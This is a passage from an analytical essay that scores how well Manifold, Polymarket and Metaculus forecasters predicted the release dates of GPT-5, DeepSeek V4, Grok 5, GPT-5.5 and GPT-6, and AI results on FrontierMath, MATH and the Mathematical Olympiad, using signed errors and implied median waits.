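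The remaining option, no announcement in 2024, paid out, and its price is more informative. *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?*, a page on the trader-tracking site Accrue, lists one trader who bought the option at an average of 26 cents and another who paid 49.9 cents. The first must have paid 26 cents or less for at least some shares, a price that implied about a three-in-four chance of an announcement in 2024. The purchases are undated, so they can't be used to calculate a signed error, but they suggest that Polymarket's traders were at some point as hopeful as Manifold's.

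On 20 September 2024, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* (2024) gave GPT-5 a 23% chance of coming out before January 2025. Polymarket's fourth-quarter question required only an announcement, so a yes may have been somewhat more likely, but by late September traders there probably expected a no too.

The same Manifold traders were much more confident that GPT-5 would be released by early 2025. They gave a 43% chance of release before February and 62% before March, so their median date was in February 2025, about six months before the actual release.

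Traders noticed that no launch was coming and corrected most of their overconfidence well before the deadlines passed. By 29 November, Manifold's *OpenAI* dashboard showed a 7% chance of release before 2025. It also showed an untitled series, apparently the one from September, in which the chance of release before March had fallen from 62% to 28%. On 15 December, the two figures were 2% and 15%.

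### From the roadmap to the release

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and set out a roadmap in which GPT-5 would follow within months. A Metaculus forecast made sometime between 22 December 2024 and 12 March 2025, possibly before the roadmap, gave a median announcement date of 5 July 2025, with an interquartile range of 1 May to 30 September. GPT-5 came on 7 August, 33 days after the median but within that range.

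Manifold's small markets gave differing forecasts that spring. In *When will GPT 5 be released?*, a market on the exact month, someone bought May shares at prices of up to 60% around mid-March. By 11 April, May was down to 29%, ahead of June at 19%, July at 15% and August at 10%. The median was in June. Only 38 people had traded, so the March price may reflect one buyer's view more than the crowd's.

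Two days later, on 13 April, a different set of Manifold questions implied a median release date in August, the month in which GPT-5 was released. The set included *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* and had a deadline for every month from February 2024 on. It put the chance of release before June at 10%, while the exact-month market had given April and May together 35%. The chance was 31% for release before July, 46% before August and 70% before September.

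Polymarket's question on whether GPT-5 would be released by 31 May 2025 resolved no. Orrery's *Will GPT-5 be released by May 31?* lists only $27,900 of trading, and the record lacks a price history. Judging by Manifold's monthly series, traders expected this result by mid-April, though a trader who had paid 60% for May in March would consider it a bad miss.

By July, traders largely no longer expected a release that month either. On 12 July, traders in Manifold's series *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave a 24% chance of release before August and 75% before September, which left 51% for August itself. A newer question, Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), stood at 19% on 13 July and resolved no on 2 August. According to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket transactions, Polymarket's question for the same date drew about $2 million in trading, much more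 than the one for 31 May.

Prices rose quickly in August. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) reported that Polymarket traders gave a 75% chance of release by Sunday 10 August, after a podcast appearance by Altman, his posts on X and leaks to the press. It also mentioned speculation that insiders had made large purchases from new accounts. If so, part of the crowd's late accuracy came from people who already knew the release date.

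OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On Metaculus, the final median for the question about its public availability was 12 August, five days after the release. The final median for the larger question, about its announcement, was 14 August, a week after the release, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 30 July to 12 September. Both distributions were still wide for forecasts made so close to the launch.

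Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on 27 February 2025 and resolved yes, with a final forecast of 99.9%. That final forecast is very little evidence of the crowd's foresight. Manifold's price on 13 April is better evidence, when traders correctly favoured a release before 2026 at 91%.

### How the verdict depends on the snapshot

The table gives signed errors in percentage points for deadline questions. For medians, "late" means that GPT-5 came after the crowd's date.

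| Snapshot | Platform | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Manifold | 62% before 2025 | No | +62 points |
| December 2023 | Metaculus | Median September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 10–11 months late |
| 20 September 2024 | Manifold | 23% before January 2025 | No | +23 points |
| 20 September 2024 | Manifold | 62% before March 2025 | No | +62 points |
| 29 November 2024 | Manifold | 7% before 2025 | No | +7 points |
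| 15 December 2024 | Manifold | 2% before 2025 | No | +2 points |
| 22 December 2024 to 12 March 2025 | Metaculus | Median 5 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 33 days late |
| 13 April 2025 | Manifold | 10% before June 2025 | No | +10 points |
| 13 April 2025 | Manifold | 46% before August 2025 | No | +46 points |
| 13 April 2025 | Manifold | 91% before 2026 | Yes | −9 points |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | 75% before September 2025 | Yes | −25 points |
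| 13 July 2025 | Manifold | 19% by 31 July 2025 | No | +19 points |
| Early August 2025 | Polymarket, via Digital Money Box | 75% by 10 August 2025 | Yes | −25 points |
| Final forecast | Metaculus | Median 12 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 5 days early |
| Final forecast | Metaculus | 99.9% in 2025 | Yes | −0.1 points |

For the deadline at the end of 2024, the crowd's error shrank from 62 points in December 2023 to 2 points a year later. The main Metaculus question opened on 15 March 2023 and was scheduled to close on 14 May 2026. A snapshot a quarter of the way through that period falls on 29 December 2023, during one of the crowd's more hopeful periods, when its forecast was 10 or 11 months too early.

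The public-availability question reached its quarter mark in early September 2024. Two weeks later, Manifold's prices put the median forecast in February 2025, about six months too early. The crowd expected GPT-5 too soon in both early readings, although the second is from Manifold and is only a proxy for the Metaculus figure.

For most of two years, the crowd did little better on the announcement question than a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the question's range. Metaculus' baseline score gives 0 to such a forecaster and a positive score to one who does better. The crowd averaged 7.0 over the life of the question, or about 9 without the nine months after resolution, which count as zero.

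From spring 2025 onward, traders overestimated the chance of a release by much less. Ten questions in Manifold's monthly series were still open on 13 April, and their prices added up to 6.09 expected yes outcomes. Six resolved yes because GPT-5 was released before their deadlines, so the average signed error was about +1 percentage point. Over the whole series, 19 of the 25 deadlines passed without GPT-5, but traders expected many of those questions to resolve no.

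### What counted as GPT-5

While people waited for GPT-5, OpenAI kept releasing models whose names didn't fit the old sequence. One was o1-preview, the first in a series of models that reason at length before answering. Within days of its release in September 2024, a trader on Manifold asked whether it counted as GPT-5. Another trader had earlier wondered about a "GPT-4z" no smarter than GPT-4.

Most of the rules covered in advance the possibility that OpenAI would use a different name. Manifold's series on the model "expected to be called GPT-5" accepted another name only if OpenAI made clear that it was the same anticipated model. Manifold's exact-month market excluded GPT-4.5 by name, but would have counted the next flagship model if OpenAI had abandoned GPT numbers. Its creator stated this in December 2024, after a trader asked about a possible "GPT-Orion". Polymarket also excluded GPT-4.5,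 but accepted a differently named model that followed GPT-4 "in the way that GPT-4 was a successor to GPT-3".

The American exchange Kalshi was stricter than Polymarket. Its rules, as quoted in Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* (2024), required the name GPT-5 and rejected any "spiritual successor". The same forecast could therefore have resolved yes on Polymarket and no on Kalshi if a strong model had been released under another name. The few people trading on that possibility put the chance that the two sites would agree at 96%.

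Polymarket traders were right that GPT-5 would not be publicly released in 2024. The platform's question on a release that year drew $733,000 of trading and ended with yes shares trading at well under a cent, according to Struct. Traders evidently didn't believe that o1 would count as GPT-5.

One could argue that the crowd correctly predicted the next big model and got only its name wrong. GPT-4.5 had the codename Orion, according to the background notes at Manifold, and Digital Money Box lists a stalled Orion among the problems in GPT-5's development. If forecasters in September 2024 had Orion in mind, their median date was exactly right, since GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. The December 2023 forecast would then have been about five months too early instead of 10 or 11, and it would have been almost exactly right if o1-preview counted.

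Counting GPT-4.5 as GPT-5 is too generous to the crowd, because it picks whichever release fits best after the fact, and the rules included a warning that a GPT-4.5 might come first. It is also unclear whether GPT-4.5 was GPT-5 under another name. In 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released incrementally as GPT4.x for different checkpoints* gave a 5% chance that OpenAI had released versions from GPT-5's own training run as GPT-4.x. The errors in the table should still count as errors on the questions people were answering.

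These questions are weak evidence, however, that AI advanced more slowly than the crowd expected. In 2023 most people probably pictured GPT-5 as a larger GPT-4. The GPT-5 released in August 2025 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model like those in the o-series, and chose between them for each request. By then users had had o-series models for almost a year. A forecaster could have been right about how capable OpenAI's models would be at the end of 2024 and still have lost money on every question about a GPT-5 release deadline that year.

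## Questions on DeepSeek V4, Grok 5 and GPT-6, 2025 to 2026

The crowd expected GPT-5 too soon, but it did not make the same error on all four of the other models that the platforms had questions on in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, after several Polymarket deadlines had passed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, much as traders expected, and began rolling out GPT-6 in September, at least six months before Metaculus's median date. Grok 5, from Elon Musk's xAI, does not appear to have come out by early October.

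### DeepSeek V4's missed deadlines

Traders were betting on DeepSeek V4 a year before it was released. Polymarket's question on a release by 30 April 2025 drew $167,000 of trading, and Struct's record of it ends with "no" shares at 99.9 cents. That August, DeepSeek released an update, V3.1, which moved prices in Manifold's *When will Deepseek V4 be released?* With 13 days of August left, one trader complained that the price for a July or August release was too high. Neither record includes a price early enough to score.

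More evidence is available for 2026. Polymarket ran a series of deadline questions that began on 28 February, and at one point Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by...?* listed nine of them, with $1.3 million in total trading. The best snapshot comes from PolyPulse, another site that tracks Polymarket. Its copies are undated, but *DeepSeek V4 released by March 15?* (2026) lists 3 days left, *DeepSeek V4 released by March 21?* (2026) lists 9 and *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31?* (2026) lists 19, which suggests that all three were made on 12 March.

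| Deadline | Crowd forecast on 12 March | Trading so far | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 3.0% | $654,300 | No | +3.0 points |
| 21 March | 17.5% | $1,500 | No | +17.5 points |
| 31 March | 33.5% | $371,800 | No | +33.5 points |

The three forecasts have an average error of 18 points, which counts as one result because a single delay caused all three errors. The forecast for 15 March was made too close to the deadline to be a useful test, and the one for 21 March reflects very little money bet. In the remaining forecast, for 31 March, the crowd correctly considered a release unlikely.

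PolyPulse also follows accounts with a history of profitable trades. It found 78 of them in the 31 March question, leaning towards no, and estimated the true chance at roughly 10%, about 23 points below the market price. The question resolved no, but a trader who simply backed the favourite would also have won.

Manifold's traders were more hopeful. Around 1 March, somebody bought yes shares at 80% in Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* (2026), because several news outlets had reported that it would launch that week, ahead of China's annual political meetings. It did not. On 13 March, with 18 days left, one comment gave the price as 53%, and other comments from the same few days gave 48%, 64% and 78%. By 25 March the price had fallen to 10%.

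Manifold's 53% is much less reliable than Polymarket's 33.5%. Manifold's question had only 32 traders in late March, while Polymarket's had 1,416 by Struct's count. According to one of the comments on Manifold, the price stood at 78% just after two purchases of 200 mana each. All the bets explained in these comments carry a robot icon, which suggests that software placed them. Manifold's question was also easier to satisfy because it required only an announcement, while Polymarket's required a model that the public could use.

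### From a price to an expected wait

The question's No resolution on 31 March doesn't show how late V4 was, because it would have resolved the same way whether V4 came out on 2 April or in 2028. Measuring the delay requires a forecast distribution over release dates, and the market price for a single deadline gives only one point on that distribution.

The simplest way to fill in the rest is to assume that the chance of release is the same every day until it happens. Let *p* be the price and *d* the number of days to the deadline. The chance of getting through *d* days without a release is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *t* days without one is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*d*). The median wait is the *t* that makes this one half:

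median wait = *d* × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

On 12 March, *p* was 0.335 and *d* was 19. The daily chance of release was therefore about 2.1%, and the median wait was 19 × 0.693 / 0.408, or 32 days, which gives 13 April. V4 came out 43 days after the snapshot, eleven days later than the median. This was hardly an error, because the chance of waiting at least that long was 0.665^(43/19), or about 40%, which puts the release near the 60th percentile of the distribution that Polymarket's price implied.

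Manifold's 53% on the following day implies a median wait of 17 days and a 17% chance of waiting the actual 42 days or more, which puts the release near the 83rd percentile. But these estimates depend heavily on which of that week's prices one uses. The chance of a wait that long was 22% at a price of 48%, 9% at 64%, and 2% at the 78% that one trader saw with 16 days left. Prices from the same week can therefore support either the claim that Manifold's traders were reckless or the claim that they were merely unlucky.

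The Polymarket series has three deadlines priced on the same day, which allows a rough check on the assumption of a constant daily chance. The prices imply a chance of about 1.0% a day up to 15 March, 2.7% a day from then to 21 March, and 2.1% a day for the rest of the month. The rate was fairly steady after the first few days, and allowing for the slow start moves the median by only about a day.

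The assumption works less well when traders have a particular date in mind. If a company has booked a launch event for the 20th, it has almost no chance of releasing its model on the 12th and a large chance of releasing it on the 20th. The formula will also produce a long-range estimate from the price for a deadline two weeks away, even though that price contains little information about whether a model will take six months or two years.

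A later price reflects less well on Polymarket's crowd. *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?*, a machine-written page on a site about prediction markets, puts the chance at 61.5%. It also lists the question as settled on 1 April, two weeks before the deadline, so the site probably copied the price that day. If so, traders had become more confident just after another deadline had passed without a launch. The implied median wait had fallen to 10 days, and the implied chance of a launch within two weeks was more than twice the 26% given by the daily rate of 12 March.

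Traders may have expected a mid-April release. On the same site, *DeepSeek V4 released by April 7?* gives only a 3.2% chance for a deadline a week earlier, apparently as of 4 April. According to Struct, the 15 April question ended with "no" shares at 99.9 cents, so the signed error would be +61.5 points, the largest in the series. That figure is provisional until someone checks the date against Polymarket's own price history.

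### Whether a preview counted

Around 9 March, traders discussed an update to DeepSeek's website that appeared to be a smaller model called V4-Lite, though DeepSeek never confirmed this. One trader asked whether V4-Lite alone would settle Manifold's March question, and the question's creator said it would not.

Polymarket's rules for 15 March, which Struct reproduces, didn't mention such a model, and neither did those for 31 March. They required the next major release in the V series and excluded only intermediate versions such as V3.5. The 21 March question, which was probably new on 12 March because it had so little trading, excluded V4-Lite and V4-Mini by name, according to Struct's copy. If DeepSeek had formally launched V4-Lite on 20 March, the 21 March question would have resolved no, but traders could still have disputed the 31 March question. Treating a series of deadlines as a single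 distribution over dates assumes that every deadline has the same rules, but the 21 March rules were different.

The rules for 15 April also excluded experimental and preview releases "that are not positioned as the new V flagship model". On 24 April, DeepSeek (2026) released "DeepSeek-V4 Preview", which consisted of two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Anyone could download them or use them on DeepSeek's chat site or through its API.

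By then the 15 April deadline had passed, but Polymarket had another question open on V4's release date, with the same clause about previews. The crypto news site Coinlive reported that this question went through three rounds of UMA disputes. Those who wanted it to resolve no argued that DeepSeek had released V4-Preview, not the official V4.

The case for yes seems stronger. The clause excluded only previews that weren't the new flagship, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* described these as previews of the company's "latest flagship models". DeepSeek had also redirected the names of its two existing models to V4-Flash and planned to retire those names in July, so it was presumably treating the preview as their successor. Traders came to agree, and the last yes shares on Struct in the outcome "on or prior to April 24" sold for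 99.9 cents. That price strongly suggests that the preview counted, although it isn't an official resolution.

The crowd would look much worse if the decision had gone the other way. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that DeepSeek later replaced the V4-Flash preview with an official version, V4-Flash-0731. If the name refers to 31 July, that version came 141 days after the 12 March snapshot, when Polymarket's price implied only a 5% chance of a wait that long. Even then, someone could have objected that Flash was the smaller model, not the flagship.

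The release date was also open to dispute. DeepSeek dated its announcement 24 April, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the models were available as of 23 April. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a morning launch in China happens on the previous evening in New York, and Polymarket's rules use New York time. The difference didn't matter for an outcome that covered both days, but it could decide a question about a single day.

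### Grok 5

xAI's Grok 5 had Polymarket deadlines on 31 December 2025, 31 March 2026 and 30 June 2026. Under the rules in Struct's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?*, an open beta would have counted, so long as xAI announced it and anyone could join. Traders therefore had less reason to worry about the word "preview" than with DeepSeek.

Only the June deadline has a usable price. Struct's *Grok 5 released by December 31?* records $131,000 of trading by 455 people, but not what they expected before the deadline. Orrery's *Grok 5 released by March 31, 2026?* shows a price of 0 cents in June, when the answer was already obvious. Without earlier prices, neither question can be counted as a crowd error.

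On 25 April, yes shares in Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* were at 9 cents, down 5.5 cents in a week. Traders had exchanged only $237 in the previous 24 hours. In mid-May, Struct listed trades made within about 15 hours at prices from 10 to 29 cents, most of them for less than $20. With around six weeks left, 10 cents implies a median wait of ten months and 29 cents a median wait of three. Because such small trades moved the implied wait by half a year, the market prices can't be used to determine when the crowd expected Grok 5.

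Taken at face value, the April price was quite pessimistic. A 9% chance of release over 66 days implies a median wait of about 16 months, or a release in August 2027. It also implies a 79% chance that Grok 5 would still be unreleased in early October 2026, as it seems to be. Grok 5 therefore isn't late yet by the crowd's April forecast, and the signed error on the June deadline is only +9 points. Traders may have been much more hopeful in 2025, but testing that would require a price from well before the December deadline.

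### GPT-5.5

A week before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 64% chance of release by that date, according to *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026). They gave an 89% chance of release by 30 April, apparently at about the same time. If the daily chance of release is assumed to be constant, both prices imply a median wait of four to five days, so the assumption fits well here.

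GPT-5.5 came on the last day before the 23 April deadline ran out, about two days after the median, although the signed errors of −36 and −11 points make the crowd look too cautious. The sign of a single error shows only how the question resolved, so the percentile is more informative here. GPT-5.5 was at about the 64th percentile, slightly later relative to expectations than DeepSeek V4 was by Polymarket's price of 12 March.

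The crowd deserves less credit for its final prices. Value The Markets' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* reported that the 23 April price jumped from 61% to 86% the day before the release, and Miller attributed the rise to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A later article, Miller's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Launch* (2026), gives 84% for "the previous week". That probably refers to the time of the jump, since the price seven days before was 64%.

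Some late jumps may come from people with inside knowledge. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew described a handful of accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

### GPT-6

exmateriae's *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (2025) opened on Metaculus on 22 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. In September the median forecast was 6 May 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028. The median was 9 March 2027 in October and 27 May 2027 in November, when the question was listed among those related to H559's question on GPT-5 (2023).

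OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, between 187 and 266 days before those medians. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers following "in the coming days". The official resolution date could depend on which group counts, but either way GPT-6 probably came earlier than the crowd expected. The earliest of the three lower quartiles was 26 September 2026, in Metaculus' October forecast, so even general access two weeks after the first customers would have come before it. Axios also reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, so GPT-6 could have come even sooner.

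The GPT-6 question had only 15 to 17 forecasters, compared with more than 1,200 for GPT-5. Their median forecast moved 58 days earlier between September and October and then 79 days later by November, while the number of forecasters rose by one each time. The exact dates therefore mean little, but all three medians put GPT-6 between 19 and 22 months after GPT-5. At the end of 2023, forecasters had expected GPT-5 about 18 months after GPT-4, which is nearly the same gap. OpenAI actually took 29 months to release GPT-5 and 13 to release GPT-6, so the forecasts went from too early to too late mainly because OpenAI's pace changed.

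Manifold had a deadline question on the same model, *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st* (2026), which stood at 14% on 7 March and, in a later Manifold copy, at 9% on 9 May. It had to resolve no, so the signed errors are +14 and +9 points. By this measure, Manifold's traders slightly overestimated the chance of a release before the deadline, while Metaculus forecasters expected the model far too late.

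Converting the prices to median release dates removes most of the contradiction. A 14% chance over 85 days implies a median in early April 2027, in line with Metaculus. A 9% chance over only 22 days implies mid-October 2026, about six weeks after the actual release. The implied date moved almost half a year earlier even though the price fell five points, because much less time remained. However, the October date is sensitive to small pricing errors, which traders have little to gain by correcting. If the true chance in May was 4%, the median wait was more than a year.

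The table applies the same conversion to all four models.

| Model | Snapshot (2026) | Price and deadline | Median wait | Actual wait | Percentile position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 12 March, Polymarket | 33.5% by 31 March | 32 days | 43 days | 60th |
| DeepSeek V4 | 13 March, Manifold | 53% by 31 March | 17 days | 42 days | 83rd |
| DeepSeek V4 | About 1 April, Polymarket | 61.5% by 15 April | 10 days | 23 days | 79th |
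| GPT-5.5 | 16 April, Polymarket | 64% by 23 April | 5 days | 7 days | 64th |
| Grok 5 | 25 April, Polymarket | 9% by 30 June | 485 days | More than 160 days | Above the 20th |
| GPT-6 | 7 March, Manifold | 14% by 31 May | 391 days | 180 days | 27th |
| GPT-6 | 9 May, Manifold | 9% by 31 May | 162 days | 117 days | 39th |

None of these positions is extreme. The waits forecast to be short ran longer than the median forecast, while GPT-6's wait, forecast to be long, ran shorter. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how much the choice of questions matters. The deadline rule excludes Metaculus's GPT-6 question for now because Metaculus scheduled it to run until 1 January 2029. GPT-6 then appears only through Manifold's question, as a release that didn't come by June. With percentile positions, a researcher can count GPT-6 as below the 25th percentile on Metaculus and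 Grok 5 as somewhere above the 20th on Polymarket.

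## Questions on benchmarks, mathematics and general AI

A company can hold back a finished model for months, so predicting a release date partly means guessing the company's schedule. Test scores depend more on what AI systems can do. Crowds forecast some scores too high and others too low, and they made both errors on one mathematics test within nine months.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem would take a researcher several hours. In November 2024 the best systems solved under 2% of the problems. Around 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and claimed it scored about 24%.

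Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved no. The crowd forecast was 14% in autumn 2025, a signed error of +14 points. Forecasters listed a recent result of 49% as a reason to go higher. As reasons to go lower, they listed a ban on tools and a guess that 10% of the benchmark was faulty. If that guess was right, the maximum score would be about 90%, and reaching 85% would mean solving nearly every sound problem.

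The forecast may well have been higher in the weeks after o3. The best guide to that period is a companion question with a much smaller crowd, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). On 22 February 2025, its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. A bell curve with those quartiles gives about a 16% chance of a score above 85%. So even people who expected o3's successors to do very well probably didn't think a score above 85% was likely.

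In the weeks before o3, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* fell from 40% on 15 November 2024 to 29% on 16 December. Anything that happens before 2026 also happens before 2027, so these figures are upper limits on the chance traders could consistently have given the earlier deadline. The 2027 question stood at 35% on 19 April 2026. Its deadline is 31 December, so it can't be included in the count until January, whatever AI systems have scored since April.

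The crowd made a larger error in forecasting the score itself. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, the best result at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. That is near the 10th percentile of Metaculus's February forecast, using the same bell curve. By the last estimate on Metaculus, from 22 forecasters, the forecast had fallen to 42.4%.

In February, Manifold's traders also overestimated 2025's best FrontierMath score, but by October they were underestimating it. The site hosted *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* as a sweepstakes market, which closed on 12 February with 14 traders, and as a play-money market, which had 113 traders by 29 October.

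| Best score at the end of 2025 | 12 February 2025 | 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% (the outcome) | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

The outcome fell between the 15th and 27th percentiles of the February prices and between the 73rd and 82nd percentiles of the October prices. According to a comment on Manifold, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December, scored about 40%. By October, traders had correctly noticed that progress that year was slower than they had expected, but they gave too little weight to the chance that one more model would raise the score.

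Traders also disagreed about which scores would count. OpenAI had reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, using its own software and more computing time. One trader on Manifold objected that this was more than double what Epoch had measured for the same model, while another thought the rules clearly allowed it. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved yes on 31 January 2025, apparently because of OpenAI's reported score.

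The 30% question resolved eleven months before its deadline. That deadline has since passed, so the question counts, but it is useful only with a forecast from before o3, when traders probably gave it low odds. Manifold had to replace the score bands in its market on the best result because AI had "already exceeded expectations", according to the new market's description. The crowd's forecasts therefore seem to have been too low before o3, too high in the two months after it and too low again by autumn.

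By 16 December 2025, the 85% threshold was out of reach, with two weeks left and the best score at less than half of what a yes required. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, which had only nine traders, still gave it a 6% chance.

### An older mathematics test and a coding contest

MATH is an easier benchmark of competition problems for school students. In *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best score on two dates. For the first, apparently in 2023, the crowd's median was 76.3% and its lower quartile 70.7%, but Metaculus recorded a result of 69.6%. Well-calibrated forecasts should have results below the lower quartile, as this one slightly was, a quarter of the time.

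The median forecast for the later date was 97.2%, so the actual score could exceed it by at most 2.8 points but could fall short by much more. Averaging errors in percentage points would therefore make the crowd look too optimistic on nearly saturated tests. Using the percentile position avoids this problem.

Some questions resolved no, as the crowd expected. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), a Metaculus question about a website that runs programming competitions, drew 489 forecasters and resolved no, with a final forecast of 0.8%. The count should include this question as well as those that fell short of the crowd's expectations, but with the forecast from 1 February 2024, the date Metaculus used for its spot scores, instead of the final one.

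### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) recorded a disagreement in February 2022 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests up to 2025 would win gold at that contest, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

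Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* let people bet on the disagreement and eventually drew about 2,900 traders. From the start, they thought gold was more likely than either man did. An early trader reported under Christiano's post that he had bet the price down from 58% to 40%, which he considered a steal. The price rose sharply in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a system that had reached silver-medal level. It went as high as 85% in early 2025, which one trader on Manifold called "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

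A separate question about the 2025 contest had clearer rules and more prices with known dates. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required an AI to reach a gold-medal score under the human time limits and without the internet, and required reliable publications to report it within a month of the contest.

| Snapshot | Price | Signed error, given a yes |
|---|---|---|
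| 31 January 2025 | 77% | −23 points |
| Spring 2025 | 69% | −31 points |
| 24 May 2025 | 51% | −49 points |
| 9 July 2025 | 38% | −62 points |

The errors grew as the contest approached, whereas with GPT-5 they shrank. On 12 July the older market stood at 45%. A week later OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Google announced the same score the following Monday. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), prediction markets had put a low probability on gold that year, which was true of the July prices but not the January ones.

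Traders had good reason to become more doubtful. In the spring, researchers tested leading language models on problems from the American olympiad, which requires written proofs, and the models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 soon scored about 25%, according to a comment on Manifold, but that was still far from gold. DeepMind's silver-level system had also taken days on some problems, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three.

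This evidence was about publicly available models, and the traders were right about those. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July. Its creator relied on tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on new contest problems, in which no public model came close to gold. One trader pointed to a paper that seemed to show otherwise, but the creator rejected it because the model had been given hints. The traders' big error was to assume that the laboratories had nothing much better in private.

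The July prices may also have been less wrong than an error of −62 points suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If one of the five had been harder, the same models might have won silver, and the question would have resolved no. Another year's problems could have led to a different result, so a single contest is weak evidence of whether 38% was a reasonable price.

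### How the Olympiad markets paid out

The older Manifold market was to resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, but the two had described different criteria. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano about an AI built before the contest. A new model that succeeded on the July problems in December would have met only Yudkowsky's criterion.

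Christiano explained on Manifold how he would judge his side. A company would have to choose its software and settings before seeing the problems, give fully correct answers to enough of them to win gold, and stay within the time limit. He would generally accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He added that he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if the company had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

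OpenAI had used three former medallists to grade its proofs, and some people at first doubted that this was enough. One commenter under Christiano's post thought the announcement didn't yet meet the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and noted that the market had jumped to 93%. Google's result removed most of the doubt, because the president of the IMO confirmed the score. By 22 July the mathematics part of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had resolved yes. The main market appears to have resolved yes too, though a final tally should check this against Manifold's own data.

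Manifold had a sweepstakes copy of the main market under the same title, marked "resolved Dec 9" and "N/A", so it is easy to record the main market as cancelled by mistake. The copy's page already existed in May 2025, two months before the contest, so it isn't evidence of how anyone judged the result.

Polymarket's question on the same achievement almost certainly resolved no. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* records about $1 million of trading by 929 people, with the last yes shares selling for 0.1 cents. The rules recognised only two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. The first required developers to publish their system openly before the contest, and the second was a competition for open models. Neither OpenAI nor Google competed on those terms.

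In spring 2025 a Manifold trader was puzzled that AI's chance of gold was 30% on real-money markets but 70% on Manifold. Another trader correctly guessed that different rules explained the gap. If both prices were for the outcomes described above, the real-money error was +30 points and Manifold's was −30. The average error would be zero, which would suggest perfect calibration, although both crowds might have had the same view of AI.

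### The plateau question

Most of these questions resolve yes if AI improves, but Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* resolves yes if it doesn't. An undated set of forecasts, apparently made before the models came out, put the chance of a plateau at 20% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, 18% for Google's Gemini 2 Ultra and 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

These become 80%, 82% and 91% chances of continued progress when reversed. If all three parts resolved no, the reversed errors would be −20, −18 and −9 points, and the crowd would have been slightly too cautious. If GPT-5 alone counted as a plateau, its reversed error would be +91 points, outweighing the other two.

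The three forecasts therefore shouldn't enter a tally until somebody has checked how each part officially resolved. A general impression that AI kept improving isn't enough, because the answer depends on how "plateau" was defined, and a model can be better than the last one in most ways and still fall short of whatever gain the rules required. Metaculus could also have annulled a part if a company never released a model that matched the name.

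### A survey with the same questions for everybody

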